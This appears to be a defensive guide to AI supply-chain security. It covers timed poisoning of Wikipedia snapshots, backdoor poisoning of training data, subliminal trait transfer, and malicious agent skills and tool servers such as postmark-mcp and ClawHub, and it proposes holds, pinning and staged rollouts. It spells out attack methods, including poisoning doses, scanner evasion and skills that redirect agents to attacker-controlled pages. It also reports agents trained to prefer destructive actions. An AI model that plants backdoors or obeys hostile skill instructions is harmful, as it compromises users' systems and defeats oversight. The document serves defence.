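Wikipedia forbids programs from copying its live pages in bulk and publishes snapshots instead. Anyone can edit an article, and other editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a bad edit stays in a snapshot permanently if it is in place when the snapshot program reaches the article. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for making a bad edit just before the program gets there.

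The timing was easy to predict. English Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, going through the articles in order over nearly a day, at about the same speed each time. From the previous snapshot, the researchers could usually predict when the program would reach an article to within about 30 minutes. They then estimated the share of articles an attacker could poison:

share poisoned = average over all articles of (1 if the edit comes before the snapshot, otherwise 0) × (chance that nobody reverts it before the snapshot)

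With the best timing, an attacker could poison an estimated 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For 35 other languages, estimates ranged up to 25.3%, and 22 of those Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this on a large scale, but an attacker who wanted to poison only a few hundred articles wouldn't need that scale.

A user-side cooldown has no effect here, since the file is the same a month later. Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to how Wikipedia makes the file. The first is to visit the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took an average of 2.5 hours to revert a bad edit, so a random order would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles. This estimate assumes that the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

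The second is a hold, in which Wikipedia would take the snapshot, wait, and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime before releasing it. Corrections would be limited to trusted editors because an attacker could otherwise use the wait to delete good text. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots. Users can get much the same protection themselves because Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit. A company can download a snapshot, wait, and replace each version that an experienced editor has since reverted.

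### How many bad edits a hold removes

In *Study of vandalism survival times*, Cobb (2009) examined 100 random English articles, found vandalism in the history of 25, and timed how long the latest case in each of those 25 had lasted. Carlini and colleagues timed reverts over 18 months in 2021 and 2022. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 bad edits just before a snapshot.

| Hold | Removed, by Carlini and colleagues' data | Removed, by Cobb's data | Left of 1,000, by Cobb's data |
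|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 64% | 360 |
| 1 day | 90% | 80% | 200 |
| 1 week | not reported | 84% | 160 |

Cobb's figures are lower partly because they include two cases that nobody had corrected, while Carlini and colleagues could time only edits that somebody reverted. But with 25 cases, each one counts for four percentage points.

Newer data suggest that 90% in a day is too optimistic. *Spike*, an entry in Wikimedia's task tracker, Phabricator, reports that 78% of reverts on Wikipedias since 2020 came within 48 hours. The true share may be a little lower, because the tag behind this figure covers only the 15 edits before a revert. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) counted 16,381 reverted edits by newcomers, and 77% of the reverts came within 48 hours. *Spike* first gave 55% for all Wikimedia projects, but many of the late reverts in that count were data errors.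 In a sample from English Wikipedia, half of the reverts recorded after 48 hours were false.

The first day of a hold provides most of the protection, as it does for packages. A week is still reasonable, because few companies need a new copy of Wikipedia urgently and the extra six days might remove another 40 of every 1,000 bad edits.

The curve has this shape because several kinds of checking run at different speeds. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia* distinguishes filters that block an edit before publication, bots that revert within seconds, people who watch the list of new edits, and people who come across damage days or years later. Geiger and Halfaker's *When the Levee Breaks* (2013) found that the time to revert almost doubled when the main anti-vandalism bot on English Wikipedia broke down for several periods in 2011, although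 people eventually reverted the edits the bot would have caught. A company that relies on a one-hour hold should therefore check that the bots were running.

Other languages may need a longer hold. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wikipedia Patrolling Measurement*, 68% of the edits made to Swedish Wikipedia in October 2024 were still unreviewed, although most looked low-risk. German and Polish Wikipedia had a noticeable share of unreviewed edits that looked risky. If the hold ends only when someone has reviewed the edit, it could last months. Some Wikipedias show readers a new edit only after an experienced user approves it, and *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024) found that waits on 11 of them ranged from minutes to months. A company could instead set a fixed date and use the last approved version of any article with edits still waiting.

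These figures come mainly from ordinary vandalism, which is easier to spot than deliberate poisoning. Cobb judged 84% of it to be "just adolescent fooling around". About 8% seemed to come from people who wanted to leave a permanent but almost invisible mark, such as a misspelt name, and one subtle change had lasted more than two years. A hold would probably catch fewer edits from an attacker who writes plausible sentences than the table suggests.

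### Finding 250 documents in a large corpus

A few surviving documents may be enough to plant a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each model's training text to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

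Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would have been 260 million tokens. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total.

250 documents isn't a universal threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poisoning depends on the model's size and on how far training has progressed. But even if an attack needed ten times as many documents, checking a random sample would rarely reveal it.

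If n is the number of documents someone reads and N is the number in the corpus, then

chance of seeing at least one of the 250 = 1 − (1 − n/N)²⁵⁰

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were about as long, the largest model's corpus of 260 billion tokens contained about 155 million documents. The reading times below are based on one minute per document and 2,000 working hours a year.

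| Documents read | Chance of seeing a poisoned one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.16% | 17 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 1 month |
| 100,000 | 15% | 10 months |
| 1 million | 80% | 8 years |
| 1.84 million | 95% | 15 years |

The reader would also have to recognise the document as poisoned, which is easy if the text is gibberish but harder if it makes a persuasive false claim. Finding one poisoned document would help a lot, though, because the others probably contain the same trigger and a text search could find them.

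### Filtering text from the web

Programs can check every document, and they can be much stricter with training text than with packages, because losing 1% of 155 million documents to false alarms would hardly affect the model. A package registry has to be more careful, since blocking a harmless package hurts its publisher. A filter would have to catch 60% of 250 poisoned documents to leave only 100, which was too few to work in the experiment. However, an attacker can add more. If the filter catches 90%, the attacker would need about 2,500 documents to get 250 through.

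In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much poison gets through the filters developers already use. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, they put test comments into saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers train on. They then ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training set.

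- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the comments were still there after a program had extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5% of those then passed the filters for format, language and quality.

Multiplying the three gives 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 comments in the finished data would have to post on about 190,000 pages, which automated posting makes possible. But 250 comments might not be enough, because the test comments averaged 37.5 words, much less than the 1,680 tokens in Souly and colleagues' documents.

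The filters removed most of the poisoned comments by rejecting whole pages for ordinary reasons such as poor writing, not by detecting attacks. They let through 7.2% of natural comments, not much more than the 5.5% of poisoned ones. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted claims.

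They also trained models on such comments to favour one company over its rival. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the highest dose raised the preference for the attacker's choice by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after the model was trained as an assistant. This suggests that assistant training can weaken planted opinions. It may not weaken backdoors, since the sleeper agents described earlier kept theirs through safety training.

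A hold on web text is harder to arrange than one on Wikipedia, because most of the web has no moderators whose corrections a developer could use. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added user comments as risky. A developer could go further and accept only text that appears in two crawls some weeks apart. That would exclude spam that site owners delete between crawls, but a comment on an abandoned blog would still be there at the second crawl. Leaving out comment sections would be simpler and more effective, but it would also remove some useful discussion.

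### Fine-tuning sets

Fine-tuning sets are often small enough for someone to read in full. A set of 1,000 examples takes about 17 hours to read at a minute each. Sampling also works much better than for pretraining text. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has a 92% chance of including at least one. If only 50 are poisoned, the chance is 39%.

Adding clean data to a suspect training set is a poor substitute for reading it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sets in which some examples taught the model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

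Automatic checks can fail on fine-tuning data because a poisoned example may look ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs designed to flag unusual text and a language model that graded the quality of each example. The attack used normal, harmless questions and answers on the dataset's subject, and was meant to make the finished model leak private training data. Most versions of the filters detected no poisoned examples. A person reading the same examples might not have done much better.

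A dataset on a model hub also lacks most of what makes Wikipedia's holds work, because one account usually controls it and nobody patrols its changes. As with model weights, the company should therefore wait only as long as its own checks take, and should pin the commit it has checked.

Pinning also makes later checks less work. When a new version comes out, a program can list the examples that differ from the approved version. If someone has stolen the owner's account and added 250 examples to a set of 100,000, the reviewer only has to read those 250. If nearly every line has changed, even just in formatting, the comparison doesn't narrow the search, and the company should review the new version as a new dataset.

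The review has to cover the dataset's files as well as its examples. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face used a malicious dataset to attack the software that processed it, so reading the dataset's text would not have been enough to catch it.

### Harmless-looking data that carries a trait

Some data has a problem that even a careful reader can't find, because the problem isn't in the data's meaning. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

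1. The researchers tell a model, the "teacher", that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

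The effect also occurs with ordinary text, not only numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary text, and strict checks confirmed that the meaning had stayed the same. Students still picked up the teacher's preferences. Their preference for dolphins rose by about 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 when the text contradicted that preference.

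Unsafe behaviour can spread this way too. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained students on filtered records of a teacher agent that preferred destructive actions such as deleting files. An AI auditor then checked the 1,200 remaining records and removed one. The students still chose destructive actions about as often as before, although results varied widely between training runs.

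The main condition for transfer is that the teacher and the student start from the same base model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) gives the theoretical reason: when the two share a base model, one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The evidence for transfer is mixed when they start from different models.

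Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on how people train and use the student. The effect appeared when they used LoRA, a common method that saves compute by training only a small set of additional weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a small move towards the teacher need not be visible in the student's answers. The prompt also mattered. A student trained under Qwen's standard instructions mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the same instructions, but in only 13% with no instructions, compared with 9% for the original model.

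These conditions make subliminal learning unreliable, but a company can easily meet them by accident. Many people fine-tune the same few open models with LoRA and always use the standard instructions. An attacker could publish a useful dataset written by an altered copy of one of those models. A negative test with one kind of data doesn't rule out an effect with another. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1 with number lists, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports passing a liking for tigers to a version of the same model through paraphrased instructions.

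Cleaning the data more thoroughly may not solve the problem. After *The Balloon Effect* (2026) fixed the number values that carried the trait, student models still differed according to their teacher, but the remaining effect pushed their preferences in the opposite direction.

Because reading the examples can't reveal a trait of this kind, a company should find out which model wrote them, which the provenance record described earlier would include. If the company can get that model, it can test the model directly, as *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests. Otherwise it can fine-tune a model from a different family, or train all the weights, which costs more. Testing the finished model helps only with traits that somebody thinks to test for.

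Some evidence suggests that backdoors spread less easily in this way than general preferences do. In the study of destructive agents, one teacher learned to prefer destructive actions mainly after a trigger phrase, and its students inherited none of this preference. But only half of the teacher's training examples showed destructive behaviour, so the trait may have been too weak to pass on.

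## Admitting agent plugins, skills and tool servers

A plugin can do harm the first time an agent uses it, whereas a poisoned dataset does harm only after someone trains a model on it, which leaves time for checks. Kapner (2026) warns in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* that installing a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gives a stranger's code full access to the user's terminal, files and environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys. Holding back a plugin is also harder than holding back a package, because a plugin may load part of its behaviour from elsewhere each time it runs.

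### What can change after approval

Editor extensions and many tool servers are ordinary packaged code. A tool server gives an agent functions to call, such as sending an email or searching a database, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). One that runs on the user's own machine is often an npm or PyPI package with a version number and an upload date, so a cooldown works on it as on any other package.

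A skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and sometimes a few scripts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads one. At startup, the agent adds the name and description of every installed skill to its standing instructions. It reads the rest of a skill only when a request seems to match the description. If the skill's instructions tell it to run a script, it receives the script's output but not the code. A hostile sentence in the description can therefore affect an agent that never uses the skill. This gives the description the widest reach of any part of the skill and makes it risky for a reviewer to skim.

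When a user approves a skill, the approval applies to the skill's name, not to a particular version of its text. If the author later rewrites the instructions, the approval still applies. Many skills also send the agent to a web page for further instructions, which the page's owner can change at any time. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822, or one in eight, relied on outside instructions that nobody had reason to trust.

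| What the plugin uses | What can change after approval | Can the user hold the change back? |
|---|---|---|
| Local tool server or editor extension | the code, through a new version | yes, by pinning the version |
| Skill folder | instructions and scripts, through an update | yes, by keeping an approved copy |
| Package that a script installs when it runs | the code, whenever someone publishes a new version | yes, by pinning every dependency |
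| Outside web page | the whole text, at any time | only by saving a copy and using that |
| Remote tool server | the whole program, at any time | no |

### One added line in postmark-mcp

Companies use Postmark to send automated emails such as invoices and password resets. Postmark had published a tool server on GitHub that lets an AI agent send email through its service. Someone copied the code and put it on npm as postmark-mcp. Postmark says it had nothing to do with this package and had never published its server on npm.

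The copy worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's own server. Koi, the security firm that found it, says its monitoring system flagged the change in behaviour. Koi contacted the developer, who didn't answer but deleted the package from npm. Koi guesses that about 300 organisations were using the package, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads led to real use.

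ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the release of version 1.0.16 to 17 September 2025. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* says Koi published its findings on a Thursday. That was almost certainly 25 September, because the public advisory, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared early the next morning. The first public warning therefore came about eight days after the upload.

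A seven-day cooldown would have ended on 24 September, a day too early, unless the developer had deleted the package by then. Nobody seems to have published the deletion date. Koi says its system caught the line as soon as the version came out. If so, Koi spent most of the eight days investigating and writing, and could have warned its customers well before it warned the public.

The 15 harmless versions would not have protected a company that watched the package for a month before approving it and then accepted updates automatically. The company would have received version 1.0.16 at once. Blocking the server's access to unfamiliar internet addresses would probably not have helped either, because the copies were ordinary emails sent through Postmark. But anyone who compared version 1.0.16 with the previous version would have had only one new line to read.

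### ClawHub's first weeks

OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and can take actions there. Its marketplace for skills, ClawHub, opened in January 2026 and has since grown to more than 58,800 skills, according to CHAINS, a research project at the Swedish university KTH. Early that year, according to Snyk, anyone with a week-old GitHub account and one text file could publish a skill. ClawHub required no signature and did no security review.

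OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that attackers published 28 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January, most of them posing as cryptocurrency trading tools. A much larger batch followed between 31 January and 2 February. It lists 386 skills from seven accounts. One account had published 354 of them, including 28 copies of the same "auto-updater", and its skills had almost 7,000 downloads.

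Most of the skills had instructions to first install a supposedly required tool, which stole passwords and wallet keys. These skills contained no malicious program themselves.

Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%, about 300 times the rate that Ali and Case found among new models on Hugging Face. Li and colleagues date the audit's publication to 1 February. The Chinese security firm Antiy counted at least 1,184 malicious skills by 5 February, but Koi had found only 824 by 16 February, when the marketplace had over 10,700 skills. The firms presumably defined or collected malicious skills differently.

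The first malicious skills went undetected for up to five days because hardly anyone was looking for them. OpenSourceMalware's team found its first malicious skill within minutes of starting, with the harmful command in plain text near the top of the file. Detection on a new marketplace can therefore stay near zero until a security firm takes an interest, and then jump. Packages on npm have had steady attention for years, so a waiting period copied from npm may be too short for a new marketplace.

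### What different waits would have stopped

In the next table, a wait counts as successful if someone had publicly warned about the plugin or removed it before the wait ended. The table includes two later cases that Li and colleagues describe.

In June 2026, researchers at Air Security got their own skill merged into a community collection and advertised it on Instagram. The skill sent agents to a documentation page the researchers controlled. After the skill had passed review and gained users, they changed the page, which gave them control of more than 26,000 agents.

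The other case is a real attack, in which a malicious skill on the catalogue skills.sh was installed more than 1.7 million times during July 2026 and stole keys and cloud credentials from programmers' machines.

| Case | Upload to public warning | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | about 8 days | no | probably not | yes |
| ClawHub skills of 27–29 January | 3 to 5 days | no | yes | yes |
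| ClawHub skills of 31 January–2 February | about a day | some | yes | yes |
| skills.sh attack of July 2026 | about a month | no | no | doubtful |
| Air Security's test | whenever the researchers chose | no | no | no |

A one-day wait stops most hijacked npm releases, but it would have stopped very few of the attacks in the table. A 14-day wait would have covered the attacks in the first three rows. A 30-day wait might also have stopped the July attack, but its exact starting date isn't public.

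The successes on ClawHub also depend on the user checking for warnings when the wait ends. In early February, after the first reports, OpenSourceMalware found most of the malicious skills still available in the project's GitHub repository. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a skill called omnicogg that JFrog exposed in March 2026 and that was still available for download in mid-May. A 30-day wait alone would have admitted it.

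A patient attacker can outlast any of these waits. InfoQ's *VS Code 1.123 Adds Two-Hour Extension Update Delay* (2026) mentions someone who bought more than 30 plugins for WordPress, the website software, planted a backdoor in them and waited eight months before using it.

### A dependency that turns harmful later

In January 2026 the security company SafeDep showed step by step, in its *Agent Skills Threat Model*, how a skill can pass an honest and careful review and still deliver malware.

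1. The attacker publishes a skill that tidies up code files. Its instructions tell the agent to run a short Python script.
2. A comment at the top of the script lists one package it needs, called halo4 in the demonstration, without saying which version.
3. The agent runs the script with uv, a Python installer. uv reads the comment, downloads the newest halo4 from PyPI and runs the script with it. At this stage halo4 is harmless.
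4. After people have reviewed and installed the skill, the attacker publishes a malicious version of halo4.
5. The next time an agent tidies a file, uv may download the new version, which runs with all the agent's permissions.

A reviewer can't find the malware at step 3 because it doesn't exist yet. Nothing in the skill's folder changes, so its hash still matches after the attack. SafeDep doesn't consider this a flaw in uv, since script authors can specify exact versions.

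Holding the skill for longer does nothing about this. Suppose a script uses ten packages without pinning them, each of which has a new version every month. Over a year, 120 new versions could reach the machine. If 1 in 10,000 is malicious, as in the earlier worked example, then

chance of at least one malicious version = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹²⁰ ≈ 1.2%

Admitting the skill on its thirtieth day instead of its first doesn't change the figure, because all 120 versions are released after admission. If the company pins all ten packages and everything they depend on, the chance falls to zero until somebody changes a pin. The 1.2% figure is too high for packages with honest owners, because the registry may remove a malicious version before the script next runs, but it is far too low for a package like halo4, because the attacker owns it and can choose the day of the attack.

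A cooldown on the packages themselves is the second-best defence. It would have delayed the malicious halo4 package, but perhaps nobody would have examined it during the delay, as with other obscure packages. Li and colleagues point out that lock files would close this route with almost no extra work for authors.

A skill can lead an agent to install malicious code even if the skill's author meant no harm. Language models write many skills and sometimes invent package names. An attacker can register an invented name, and every agent that follows the skill's instructions will then install the attacker's code. A reviewer should therefore check that each named package exists and belongs to the expected owner.

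### Tool servers that run elsewhere

A user of a remote tool server has only its address. The operator can replace the program behind it between requests, and the user has no file to hash and no earlier version to stay on. If postmark-mcp had been a remote service, the developer could have added the extra line for every user at once, and nobody outside could have compared the versions.

One advantage of remote servers is that their code doesn't run on the user's machine, so they can't read local files unless the agent sends them. OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins of 2023 and 2024 worked this way. Li and colleagues consider them safer than what followed, because each plugin had to declare a fixed list of operations and pass a review before publication. But few people wrote or used them, and OpenAI closed the scheme in April 2024.

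A company can save the list of functions that a remote server offers, with their descriptions, and block the server if the list changes. This catches a new function or a hostile instruction added to a description, but not a function that starts doing something else while its description stays the same. If the server's code is public, the company can run a pinned copy in-house and control when its code changes. Otherwise, the main protection is to give the server access to as little as possible.

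### VS Code's two-hour delay

Since version 1.123, which Microsoft released on 3 June 2026, VS Code has waited two hours before automatically installing new extension versions. GitHub (2026) describes the delay as a safety buffer for teams. It would have been long enough to prevent automatic installation of the malicious Nx Console version described earlier.

Judging by the package data, a two-hour delay is too short. More than half of the hijacked releases in Santos-Grueiro's sample would have outlasted it, while a one-day delay would have stopped 88% of them. Extensions may differ from packages, but Nx Console is the only malicious extension discussed here with a well-documented exposure window, and one case isn't enough to justify a shorter delay.

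InfoQ reports similar complaints from users. One pointed out that scanners flag most malicious packages quickly, but a person still has to confirm the finding, and two hours leaves little time for that. Others would rather have VS Code restrict what each extension can do, as phones do with apps.

The delay also leaves some installations uncovered. A user who clicks "Update" gets the new version immediately. Extensions from certain trusted publishers, including Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI, skip the delay. InfoQ finds this odd, because the accounts of publishers with so many users are the most valuable to steal. Such companies may protect their accounts better than most, but an attacker who stole one would reach far more people before anyone could react.

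First-time installations aren't delayed either. In *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*, jsimecek notes that VS Code added a setting on 17 June for the length of the delay, and that a request to cover new installations was still open. According to the reply, Cursor, an editor based on VS Code, already lets team administrators delay both installations and updates. A company that uses VS Code should raise the delay to at least a day. It can also cover the exempt publishers by turning off automatic updates and distributing approved versions itself.

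### What marketplace vetting catches

The malicious Nx Console extension passed the automatic checks of both Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX. Hsu says Microsoft's checks included a basic malware scan, and Open VSX's scan took three minutes. Microsoft (2025) lists continuous scanning of the whole marketplace and better detection of impersonators among its security measures, and advises publishers not to obscure their code.

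ClawHub began scanning skills after the attacks of early 2026. It uses VirusTotal, a malware-checking service owned by Google, and its own scanner, ClawScan. By 2 February, VirusTotal (2026) had found hundreds of malicious skills by analysing their written instructions as well as their scripts.

Unit 42 nevertheless found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One, published on 17 May, passed ClawHub's audit. It contained instructions for users to paste a command from a web page into their terminal, much like those in over 300 of the January skills. The omnicogg skill had its harmful command at the start of a file, followed by 22 megabytes of filler, probably added because many scanners skip very large files.

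Attackers can also move the harmful part out of the skill. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes more than 40 skills that sent users to a convincing website that hosted the malware. VirusTotal passed the skills because their files contained no malicious code. In Air Security's test, every scanner found nothing in the skill because the page it referred to was still harmless at the time.

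The five missed skills aren't enough to calculate a miss rate, because nobody has published how many malicious skills the scanners caught in the same months. Nobody has published how many harmless skills they blocked, either. ClawHub has added a third scanner, from NVIDIA, since June, but that doesn't provide either figure.

Instructions are harder to scan than code in one respect. Honest skills, like malicious ones, may ask the user to install a program, so the scanner has to judge whether the request makes sense for that skill. Li and colleagues argue that a one-line description is too vague for this. A scanner that reports every weakness is also a poor filter. SafeDep cites a study of 31,132 skills in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability. A company that rejected every vulnerable skill would lose about a quarter of those available, many of them carelessly written rather than malicious.

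A company can use a cruder rule than a marketplace could. By Koi's descriptions, 338 of the 341 malicious skills in its first audit asked the user to download a program or paste a command. Rejecting every skill that does either would have stopped those 338, but also blocked some useful skills. Catching the other three would have required someone to read the code. Two hid a backdoor around line 180 of a working search tool, and the third posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored keys to an outside address.

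### An admission procedure

The following steps assume that the company keeps its own store of approved plugins and that agents install only from there.

1. Find the plugin through its supposed maker's website, copy the exact version into the store and record a hash of every file. Pin every package it uses, including the dependencies of dependencies. If the instructions refer to a web page, save the page and change the reference to the saved copy. Reject the plugin if it won't work without fetching new instructions.
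2. Hold it for 14 days from the day the store received it, then scan it and search for public warnings. Treat a file that is too large to scan as a failure. Urgent security fixes can skip the wait but not the review.
3. Read all of the instructions and scripts, starting with the description. The malicious ClawHub skills ran to 500–700 lines, which takes less than an hour. Write down which files, internet addresses and credentials the plugin needs for its stated purpose, and question anything beyond that.
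4. Enforce that list from outside the plugin, with a sandbox, a short list of permitted addresses and a separate account for each service. An email tool might get a key that can send only from one unimportant address.
5. Turn off automatic updates. When a new version comes out, compare it with the approved one and repeat the review for whatever has changed, including the dependencies. Do the same if the plugin changes owner, even if its files stay the same.

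Step 4 can't rely on what an author declares about a skill. The skill format lets an author list the tools a skill may use, but according to Li and colleagues, Claude Code applies the list and Anthropic's software kit for building agents doesn't. A harmless stated purpose doesn't show that a skill is safe either. In December 2025, researchers at Cato Networks built a skill presented as a tool for converting images to GIFs. After the user approved it once, it downloaded ransomware and encrypted the user's files.

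The sandbox should also stop plugins from editing the instruction files that agents read at startup, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. A sentence that a skill adds there can keep influencing the agent after the skill is deleted. Logs are a poor substitute for such limits. In a demonstration by the security firm Mitiga, a skill copied a whole codebase to an outside server and left the agent's audit log empty.

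Sandboxing causes few problems for a plugin that formats text, but it may break one that has to work across all of a user's documents. Plugins that need such broad access deserve the most careful review, and a company may do better to write its own.

Some tools let administrators restrict users to an internal plugin store. In June 2026, GitHub introduced a setting that limits plugins in VS Code and its Copilot command-line agent to marketplaces that the customer company has named (GitHub, 2026). Naming only the company's own store restricts users to plugins that someone has reviewed, while including a large public marketplace gives little protection against malicious plugins there.

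A project's own files can bypass these controls. Early in 2026 the security firm Check Point disclosed that settings stored in a project could make Claude Code run commands as soon as someone opened the project, before the program had asked whether to trust it. Anthropic has fixed the flaw. Security fixes for the agent itself should skip the 14-day wait, like those for model-loading libraries.

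## Rolling out in stages and preparing a recall

An artefact can pass every admission check and still be malicious. A company can limit the damage by giving each new version to a few people first, watching what happens, and planning in advance how to recall it.

Staged adoption supplements a cooldown. Woodruff, in a passage quoted by LWN, estimates that cooldowns reduce exposure by 80–90%. Most of the remaining attacks are ones that people outside the company didn't notice before the cooldown ended, and staged adoption gives the company a chance to notice them itself. It also puts the company's staff at risk, so the cooldown should come first.

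### A written condition for each step

*Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide from the American agencies CISA and FBI and Australia's ACSC, recommends that software makers test new software, have their own staff use it, release it to a few customers, then gradually release it to the rest. It also calls for written limits on errors, a way to stop a rollout immediately, and a plan for returning to the last good version. A company with 10,000 staff that downloads a model or plugin might follow a procedure like this.

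| Stage | Who uses the new version | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test | nobody; a program runs saved requests in a sandbox | no unexplained file access or network connection, and results within an agreed margin of the old version's |
| Small group | 500 people, covering every operating system and type of work | seven days without an unexplained alarm, and an answer to every complaint |
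| Wider release | 2,500 people, then everyone | the same limits still hold, and the old version is ready to reinstall |

Anyone in the small group should be able to stop the rollout, but only a named person should be able to restart it.

Staging works only if the company decides when each machine changes version. Nesbitt describes a December 2023 attack on Ledger's Connect Kit, a library that connects websites to cryptocurrency wallets. Applications fetched the newest version each time they ran, so the malicious release reached them without anyone approving an update. Remote tool servers and unpinned dependencies prevent staging in the same way.

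### The chance that a small group notices

Let q be the chance that one user notices and reports a problem on a given day. With n users over d days,

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿᵈ

If 500 people use the new version for seven days and q is 0.0005, the chance is about 83%. It falls quickly as problems get rarer.

| q | 500 users for 7 days | Time 500 users need for an 83% chance |
|---|---|---|
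| 1 in 2,000 | 83% | 7 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.4% | about a year |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.035% | 96 years |

The bottom row shows what one might expect from a backdoor with a rare trigger. If nobody but the attacker ever types the trigger, q is zero.

For more common problems, raising q is often easier than adding users. Suppose that on any day 1 user in 20 runs into the problem and 1 in 100 of those reports it, which gives the 0.0005 above. If an easy reporting button raises that share to 1 in 10, a group of 50 will do as well as 500 did before.

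The formula depends only on the product of n and d, so 3,500 users testing for one day are as likely to notice a problem as 500 users testing for a week. But if the harm happens on installation, the larger group has seven times as many victims. Testing with a small group for longer is therefore safer unless the update is urgent.

The formula also assumes that users notice problems independently. If all 500 use Macs, they will never see malware that runs only on Windows, like the program hidden in the Mir2k models. Even one victim can be too many when the malware steals passwords, as the single infected Nx contributor showed. Staging can limit the number of infected machines, but reducing what an attacker can reach from each one requires restricted credentials.

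### What real staged releases caught and missed

Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, releases most updates in stages. Ubuntu's *Phased updates* explains that an update goes to 10% of machines at first and expands by 10 percentage points every six hours, reaching all of them after 54 hours. Each machine uses its own ID and the package's name and version to calculate whether it is in the current group, so the same people don't always get updates first. According to Ubuntu (2026), the rollout stops if crashes become more frequent or the new version produces an error that earlier versions didn't.

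A rollout can stop after most users already have the update. A status report from Ubuntu (2024) lists an update to gnome-software, a program for installing applications, that had reached 90% of users before the rollout stopped. Reaching that share takes 48 hours on the normal schedule. Crash reports can also raise false alarms, which administrators can override, as Ubuntu's *Change phasing on delivering SRU updates* describes. Crash reports would be a poor way to find a password stealer, because careful malware leaves the program working normally.

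Browser extensions and phone apps also have staged releases, but the publisher controls them. Google's *Update your Chrome Web Store item* says that publishers can release an update to a percentage of users only if the extension has more than 10,000 weekly active users. They can raise the percentage later without another review. A thief with the publisher's password could presumably choose 100% from the start, so staging mainly protects users from publishers' mistakes.

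Stopping a rollout doesn't necessarily fix the devices that already have the update. Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts* warns that when a publisher halts a release on Google Play, the Android app store, users who have received it stay on it, so the publisher has to send them a corrected version. The Chrome store has a separate rollback function that discards a partly released version and returns to the last one set to go to all users, according to Google's *Rollback a published Chrome Web Store item*. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often staged releases of apps or extensions catch malware.

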